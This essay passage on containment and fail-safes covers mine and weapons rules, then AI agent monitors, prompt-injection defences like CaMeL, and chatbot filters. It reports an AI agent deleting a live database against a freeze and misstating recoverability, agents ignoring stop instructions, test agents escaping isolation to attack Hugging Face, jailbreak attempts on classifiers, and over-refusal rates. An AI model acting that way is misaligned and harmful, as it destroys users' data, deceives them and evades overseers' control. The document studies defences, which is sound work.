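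The figures can also be tested. If none of about 3,000 mines still worked after the full 120 days, testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than one in 1,000. To confirm the 10% limit with the same confidence, they would need to test only 29 mines, if all of them destroyed themselves in time.

However, the rule limits only how long a mine stays dangerous. During the first 30 days, it can kill a civilian as easily as a soldier. Clearance teams also have to treat a deactivated mine as live, because they can't tell from the outside whether its battery is flat. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no figures.

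Many governments thought the protocol too weak, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the ban because of the threat from Russia. They remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so the failure rates it allows may matter more now than a few years ago.

### US Directive 3000.09

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive does not apply to mines and sets no numerical failure rate.

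The first version of the directive, from 2012, required only a time limit. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the added limit on area prevents the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the directive does not specify how a weapon should end an engagement. A munition that breaks off an attack in flight still has a live warhead and has to come down somewhere, so the designer must choose whether it returns, explodes in the air or crashes in an empty place.

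In the 2012 version, the US Department of Defense also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost. The 2023 version omits this rule and mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its definition of failure. The change may matter less than it seems, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If it chose its own targets when the link failed, it would have an autonomous mode and would normally need a special review.

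An autonomous weapon that leaves its limits without a link cannot get input from the operator, so under the general rule on limits it must terminate the engagement. If it stays within its limits, the directive does not specifically require it to stop because it has lost contact.

The 2023 version also relaxes a physical safeguard. Autonomous defences against missiles and similar threats have long been exempt from the special review, provided a person supervises them and they do not target people. Scharre explains that the old version required people to be in the same place as the weapon so they could switch it off by hand. The exemption now also covers weapons networked to the base they defend and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. This is convenient for the military, but operators may have to rely on a link that could fail when they need to shut the weapon down.

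Other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. This rule makes sense for AI because a retrained model may behave quite differently. However, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review if the military need is urgent.

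Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to the waiver and points out that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgement or say who decides it. It also reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Lawfare says the directive is meant to set out when a weapon needs extra scrutiny, not to ban or allow any particular type. Both descriptions fit the text, and Human Rights Watch's complaint is largely that a review process cannot replace a ban.

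It also makes a weaker criticism, suggesting that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" may cover only attacks on the wrong target and leave out other harm to civilians. The full definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war permits.

Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon that never fired would satisfy a purely defensive envelope, much as a pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy one that guarded only against low glucose.

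According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

### Can the law of war serve as an envelope?

International humanitarian law limits every attack, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to reduce that harm.

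Parts of the law of war resemble a fail-safe. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, which is a safe default. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it added a similar presumption of civilian status to its military manual in 2023.

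The US government and others who think autonomous weapons can comply with this law emphasise that it binds people. A commander can judge distinction and proportionality before launch, then choose limits on area, time and target within which that judgement will hold. A weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes does not need to assess distinction or proportionality itself.

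The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further, arguing that machines might eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Designers can choose a more cautious default for a robot because its hesitation risks equipment rather than a soldier's life. He proposed an "ethical governor", a containment layer that would check each proposed attack against coded rules and block any that broke them. Arkin demonstrated it only in simulation, where the program received the facts about the target and people had already assigned the target's military value.

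Critics doubt that anyone can write such rules for a real battlefield. A person carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender, and the difference may depend on intention or local custom. Rules for proportionality are even harder to write. Given a perfect count of the civilians nearby, the monitor would still need an estimate of the target's military value at that moment, and there is no common unit for lives and military advantage. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

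People disagree partly because they have different weapons in mind. Limits set in advance are convincing for a missile defence system that fires only at fast objects over the sea, but much less so for a munition that searches a town for armed men, because the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful can change after launch. The ICRC also distinguishes between types of weapon. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

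Some critics object to machines killing people even if the machines make no mistakes. No containment layer could resolve that objection, because it is not about errors.

### Enemies and unexpected interactions

Even a limit that is easy to check has to work when an adversary tries to defeat it. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Before fielding the weapon, developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

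The case against relying on these tests is that an enemy sees the weapon in use and then looks for a situation the testers left out. A test with 3,000 mines works because a battery runs down in much the same way on a test range as in the field. Passing 3,000 tests with known decoys gives no comparable estimate of how a target classifier will do against a decoy designed later. Rapid reprogramming helps only after the first failures, and each change may introduce new failures.

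Friendly systems can also interfere with each other, as the Patriot radars apparently did. When both sides use automated weapons, nobody can test how they will interact beforehand, because neither side will share its software. Scharre has compared the danger to the stock market's flash crash, with two automated forces responding to each other faster than people can intervene. Unlike stock exchanges, which can pause trading for everyone at once, two opposing armies have no shared way to halt their systems.

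Testing is still useful despite this argument, since all weapons face enemy countermeasures. But the argument suggests giving more weight to safeguards that work even if the classifier is wrong, such as a short time limit, a small warhead or a remote area of operation.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate a binding treaty, but the convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to do so. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

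The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

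Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly favours a treaty. He thinks the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Both can be right, because the mandate permits a binding protocol but lets any state block one.

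The experts' earlier drafts included fail-safes. A November 2024 version would have had states limit, where necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, including through self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. It set no failure rates like those for mines. The group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026, but Løvold calls the adopted report heavily watered down. The new mandate does not guarantee that any particular safeguard will be kept.

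He expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then agree on much stricter limits, including a maximum failure rate for self-destruction. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the most advanced autonomous weapons.

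## AI agents: checking every action before it takes effect

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Some of the text the model produces consists of requests, such as to read a file, send an email or pay a bill, and an ordinary program carries them out. The program returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This cycle can run for hours without human involvement.

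AI agents are in some ways easier to contain than cars or weapons. Every action reaches the containment layer as data before it takes effect, so the layer doesn't have to find a pedestrian in a camera image. Waiting is also usually safe, since a file stays intact while its deletion is on hold. But containment is difficult because the tools are so general. One agent may have access to a company's mail, code and bank account, and the same command can be routine in one folder and ruinous in another.

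Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. A layer that judges only the action can block it without knowing which of these applies.

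### From a request to a deleted file

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the model's next step is to delete an old file. A containment layer could handle the deletion as follows.

1. The model emits a typed action, a structured request with a fixed name and fixed fields. Here the name is "delete file" and the only field is the file's location. The layer discards anything that doesn't fit the format.
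2. The layer works out which file the action would really affect. A location can begin inside the project folder and lead out of it through a shortcut, so the text of the request is not enough.
3. The layer applies its rules. They might allow deletion inside the project folder if a saved copy exists, forbid it in system folders, and leave all other cases to a person.
4. The layer then carries out the action, refuses it, or puts a question to the user.
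5. The model receives the outcome and continues from there.

Checking an action before it takes effect works well when the action can do only one thing, such as deleting a file. Many agents instead have a general command line, so the layer has to check text commands that could do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code inside the script. Narrow actions avoid this problem, but a developer has to define one for everything the agent needs to do.

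*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing the rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user if not. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute an action chosen in advance, or have the language model re-examine its plan. Re-examination is the weakest response because the model being checked also serves as the fallback.

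The layer also needs a policy for what happens after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another path when a user denies permission. This helps if the new path is safer, but it can also lead to an action that the rules don't cover. In its automatic mode, Claude Code tells the agent why an action was refused and instructs it not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. This limit is sensible because repeated refusals suggest that something is wrong, even if the layer stopped every action.

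### Limiting access and keeping backups

The rules need a default for actions that nobody anticipated. Denial by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for computer security, lets an agent take only the actions on a list of permitted ones. If the list omits something, the usual result is only that the agent can't finish some harmless task.

Least privilege limits the agent's access instead of its requests. An agent that only has to summarise sales figures can use a read-only database account. The database then enforces the limit even if the containment layer has a bug. But nobody knows exactly what access an open-ended task will need, and people tend to grant too much to avoid interruptions.

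Approval prompts leave the decision to a person, who may know things that no rule covers, for example that a colleague still needs an old file. They are the most flexible of these measures, but they depend on the person paying attention.

The layer can also let an action through but make it reversible, for example by moving a "deleted" file to a holding area for 30 days or copying a database before changing it. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 files a month and one deletion is a mistake. Approving every deletion at ten seconds each would take a person almost three hours, while restoring the one file might take 15 minutes. Reversibility therefore eases the usual trade-off between false trips and missed trips, because the damage from a missed trip is easy to undo.

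Claude Code's automatic mode permits a fixed set of read-only actions. It also permits edits inside the project folder because version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, lets people review and undo them. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a learned guard model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists taking high-stakes actions without safeguards such as verification or backups as a type of agent failure.

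Backups can't undo a sent email, a published password or a payment to a thief. They also have to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete both the data and its backup can make the loss permanent.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Afterwards the agent said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back.

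The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing outside the model enforced it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a similar case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Instructing a model can make a bad action less likely, but an instruction is not a containment layer.

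Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced several safeguards. Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore a project from backup, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The first applies least privilege, and the second makes mistakes reversible. All three would work even if the agent ignored its instructions again, so they are better than a more strongly worded instruction.

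### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind, however well it is written. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can use only what the program has done so far, not what it would do later. He proved that they can enforce a rule only if every violation can be identified at a definite point, after which nothing could put it right.

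Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if, for every program run *σ* that breaks it, there is some *i* such that every possible continuation of the first *i* steps, *σ*[..*i*], also breaks it.

A monitor can enforce the rule "send no messages after reading a file" with only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, it allows every action except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the monitor stops it at that step, and no later behaviour could have made the message acceptable.

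A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect cannot enforce the rule "every customer who pays receives the service". If the customer has paid and the seller has not yet delivered, the seller may still do so, so the violation is never certain. The monitor can block the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can then do nothing. For the same reason, a layer that checks an agent's actions can enforce "never pay more than $100" but not "finish the job".

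A monitor that can only stop the program still can't enforce a deadline. It can detect the moment a deadline is missed, but it can't prevent the miss, because time passes whether or not the program runs. For example, switching off an insulin pump can't enforce a rule that a patient must never go more than two hours without insulin. Later research showed that monitors that can also insert actions or hold them back can enforce some additional rules, for example by holding a payment until the seller delivers.

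Secrecy causes a different problem because a monitor cannot tell from a single run whether an agent's message reveals a password. That depends on whether the message would have been different if the password had been different. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check. Banning all messages after the agent reads a file would keep the password safe, but it would also stop the agent from emailing a summary of a harmless report.

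Schneider also warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that the rule works only if its definition of "send" includes them all.

### A proof that holds for any model

Within these limits, an engineer can try to prove that a particular layer enforces its rules. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for the framework, the conventional software that turns a model's output into actions. The paper compares the framework to a reactor's control rods.

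Their proof treats the model as an empty procedure that can return any value of the action type. If that type includes a "read file" action with a location, the proof has to cover every location the model could name, including those of password files. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training, ability or intentions.

The proof has three parts and uses two descriptions of the layer. The abstract description defines what the layer may do, and the concrete one describes how the software works step by step.

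1. In the abstract description, every effect obeys the policy for any sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on. A forbidden action produces an event with no effect.
2. Both descriptions start in matching states. Whatever the next action is, each concrete step matches an abstract step with the same action, leads to matching states again, and preserves the safety of the effect.
3. By induction, the concrete layer obeys the policy at every step of every sequence.

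This resembles the Simplex guarantee for aircraft, except that the fallback here is to do nothing, so nobody has to build a backup controller.

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four types of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The compiled program then received both permitted and forbidden actions and recorded only the permitted ones.

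The policy restricts only which tools the agent can call, so an allowed tool that sends money would need further rules about amounts and recipients. A framework with dozens of types of action would need a longer proof. A framework with a general command line would gain little from the proof, which could show only that the model is allowed to run commands.

A valid proof can also establish less than it seems to. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications and proofs, which Dafny then checked. They normally hid the framework's code from the step that wrote the safety rules, so that the rules would not just describe what the code already did. In a comparison without this restriction, the models left one field empty because it did not match the agent under test. The rule about that field then applied to nothing and was trivially true. Dafny and all three of the pipeline's quality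 checks accepted the proof, although nothing was monitoring the relevant effect. A person therefore still needs to check whether the policy covers the real dangers.

The most important assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the layer. If the agent can reach the network through a bug in the operating system, the theorem remains true but its guarantee no longer applies. They recommend running the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, as a second barrier. But they note that attackers can break sandboxes too, and cite a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

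The method does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation. The layer can check who an email is addressed to, but not whether the email is honest, because that depends on what its words mean. Text filters have to deal with that problem.

### What CaMeL and AgentSpec cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection by splitting the work between two models. The first sees the user's request and writes a short program before either model reads outside data. The second extracts information from emails and web pages but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks that record against a policy before each action.

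Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting minutes to the address in Anna's latest email. The program finds the email, extracts the address and sends the minutes. Text hidden in the email cannot add a step that also sends the user's passwords, because the program is already complete. The hidden text could still replace Anna's address with the attacker's. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, so the policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

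*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policy checks off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The paper also describes a harder case, in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. This gives the file's author authority over the agent, and a record of where data came from cannot show which of those instructions the user would have wanted.

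CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on the model. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an agent using CaMeL solved 77% of tasks in the original evaluation, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. The benchmark, AgentDojo, combines ordinary office tasks with prompt injection attempts. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran the same benchmark on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more. They also tested their own design, CapLite, and Progent, which has the agent's own model write a least-privilege policy for each task.

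| Protection | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and they largely determine the price of using it. CaMeL did badly mainly because small models often wrote programs that would not run, in up to 68% of attempts for one model. This failure is safe because a program that doesn't run does no damage, whereas a badly written Progent policy can permit an attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports much better results for Progent with the larger model GPT-4o, where attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and task success fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

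CapLite uses conventional code to decide what the agent may do. The agent commits to a list of changes before it reads any outside data, and each recipient, amount or destination must appear in the user's request. For the email to Anna, CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm her address. Nobody answered such questions in the test, so these tasks counted as failures. Xu and colleagues had an interest in CapLite doing well, but they used the CaMeL developers' own code and policies. The two designs had similar task-completion rates.

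Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning ahead. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the first model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing that output, so developers must describe in advance exactly what each tool returns. Planning ahead is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 in a test on 17 such tasks, although the protected agent had up to five attempts at each task. The plans were long because they had to cover many possible situations.

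AgentSpec's rules interfere less with safe tasks. In a test with an agent that controls a robot arm, they reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, and the share of dangerous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, to zero in all ten categories. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, which gave the rules a considerable advantage. When a language model wrote the rules for a self-driving car, they prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios.

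False alarms were also fairly common in the code tests. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs that the rules flagged and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

AgentSpec and CaMeL address different problems, so these percentages don't show that AgentSpec is the better design. AgentSpec blocks hazards for which somebody has written a rule, and the robot test had no attacker trying to get around it. CaMeL is designed to withstand attacks that nobody has listed, which is much harder.

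### Do people read approval prompts?

When a rule cannot settle a case, the layer usually refers it to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve out of habit.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

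The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the person would have added almost no protection. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they could lose. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product.

The classifier is not reliable enough on its own either. Its first stage makes a quick decision, and its second rechecks only the actions the first has flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut false alarms on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as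 permission. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People did better in Yan's study, in which participants who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action still approved 40% of the excessive ones. They may have caught more than Anthropic's testers because the descriptions were in plain language and there were only 18 of them. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm.

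Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Yan estimates this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. The size of the difference is uncertain because this was one preprint with 113 participants, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately. But the study gives little reason to think asking people to set preferences in advance will fix the problem.

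Evidence from ordinary use suggests that the number and wording of prompts both matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to their files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products show little more than "Allow this action?", so users have to guess what they are approving.

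Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may just be easier to dislike than a single command. The difference still supports asking for approval less often and for larger pieces of work. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should show whether the user could undo the action, which would help people save their attention for actions they can't undo.

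*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes further rules for the prompt. It should show the layer's warning before the model's description, because a model can describe a dangerous command in a calm, reasonable tone. The software should never answer its own prompt, and pressing stop should cancel every open request. Four of the five systems the paper tested wait for an answer without a time limit. Waiting was a bad default for a robotaxi in a junction, but it suits an agent asking to delete a file. It is less suitable when an agent has taken a website offline for an update and needs permission to put it back.

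*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to repeated permission prompts was an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses in training

The assumption that every effect passes through the checking layer failed at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents it had meant to keep isolated, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

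The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The isolation had therefore failed without alerting the people who relied on it.

Effect exclusivity is unusually hard to maintain in a test of hacking ability, because the test measures skill at getting around barriers. The learned pilots and insulin controllers in earlier examples had no means of attacking their monitors. Even a carefully proved rule check on the agents' permitted actions cannot stop an effect that bypasses it. This is a good reason for independent barriers and for an alarm on any unexpected outside connection. The alarm doesn't require anyone to predict how an agent might escape.

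When containment fails, a company can still stop the primary system. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks after the breach. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

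OpenAI began a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

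These pauses are a fallback at the level of the organisation. They suit training well because developers can save a half-trained model and continue later, and nobody is in flight or waiting for a dose in the meantime. The main drawback is delay, which matters a great deal to a company with competitors and gives it a reason to pause late and resume early.

The monitor is the weak part. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, five weeks after the attack, and people made the decision after the harm had happened. A company could instead commit beforehand to stop all similar runs whenever a test makes an unexplained outside connection, and let an outside body decide when they may resume. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to set the standard and judge whether it has been met.

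## Chatbots: refusals, output filters and crisis responses

A chatbot is easy to stop, because a layer can withhold its words within a fraction of a second without causing a physical accident. Deciding when to stop it is harder, because the danger lies in what the words mean, which no instrument can measure. Even the layer that Moon and Varshney verified for AI agents does not cover truthfulness.

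The harm a reply does also depends on who reads it. A question about how much of a common medicine is dangerous may come from a parent whose child has opened the medicine cabinet, or from a person thinking about suicide. Both send the same request through the same channel. A shop avoids this problem with a separate emergency exit, but a chatbot usually can't avoid it.

Some harm from a chatbot's reply happens weeks later, after a reader has combined the reply with other information. The developer rarely finds out, so it gets little feedback on whether its filter was too strict or too loose.

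### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a young American and adapted to what people said to it. Within hours, a group of users got it to post racist and sexist messages, partly by using a function that repeated whatever they told it to say. Microsoft withdrew Tay after about 16 hours.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which had some 40 million users, but its record there turned out to be poor evidence of how a different public with different intentions would treat a chatbot.

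A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It repeatedly sent its followers the same message before the company took it down again. Being offline is a safe state for a chatbot only if nobody can put it back online by mistake.

Taking Tay offline was a good fallback because nobody depended on it. Current chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so developers try to contain individual replies and keep the service running.

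### Trained refusal

For the innermost layer, developers train the model to decline certain requests by rewarding refusals. This is not a containment layer in the strict sense, because it relies on the model to screen its own output.

Trained refusal can depend too much on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although an answer to either would have been equally useful to someone building a bomb.

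A chatbot that refuses when in doubt follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule for computer security, but it also denies answers to some people with innocent questions. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

Newer models do much better on their developers' tests. *Section 8*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models), gives these results:

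| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71% | 0.73% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.06% | 2.16% |

Mythos Preview made far fewer needless refusals but about three times as many errors on harmful requests. Almost all of the additional errors came from questions about illegal drugs. A looser threshold would produce this pattern, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that one kind of error fell because the other rose. The percentages also depend on which questions Anthropic put in the tests, so they don't measure the share of ordinary users who get refused.

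Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) includes safety advice. A company that builds a product on the same model without such instructions may therefore get a less careful chatbot.

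### Filters that read the question and the reply

Developers can add classifiers that score text for danger. An input classifier scores the user's message before the main model replies, and an output classifier scores the reply.

Most chatbots display a reply while they are still producing it, so an output classifier has to judge unfinished text. A reply that opens with the history of a chemical might turn into an essay or instructions for making the chemical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier, trained at Anthropic, that estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

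By the later part of training, the score for a reply after *t* tokens is the highest estimate so far:

*p*ₜ = max(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₜ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the estimate after *i* tokens. A harmless passage later in the reply can't lower the score, which makes sense because the user has already read the earlier text. But one mistaken spike is enough to stop a harmless reply. A later version smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, which reduces these false alarms but makes the monitor react slightly later.

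During one test, a participant seemed to have beaten the filter completely. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software fault that delayed the cutoff, letting up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) reach users after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The classifiers get their rules from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them. This method comes close to Manheim's dynamic envelope because people can revise the list and retrain the classifiers when a new danger appears.

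### How well Constitutional Classifiers held up

A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. Anthropic wanted to prevent these because an amateur trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers and can't easily tell which are wrong. If an attacker gets a detailed answer to 60% of questions and the failures are unrelated, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The true chance is probably higher, because a trick that works on one question often works on similar ones.

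Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which was too much for it to be put into service.

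They then built a more selective version and tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

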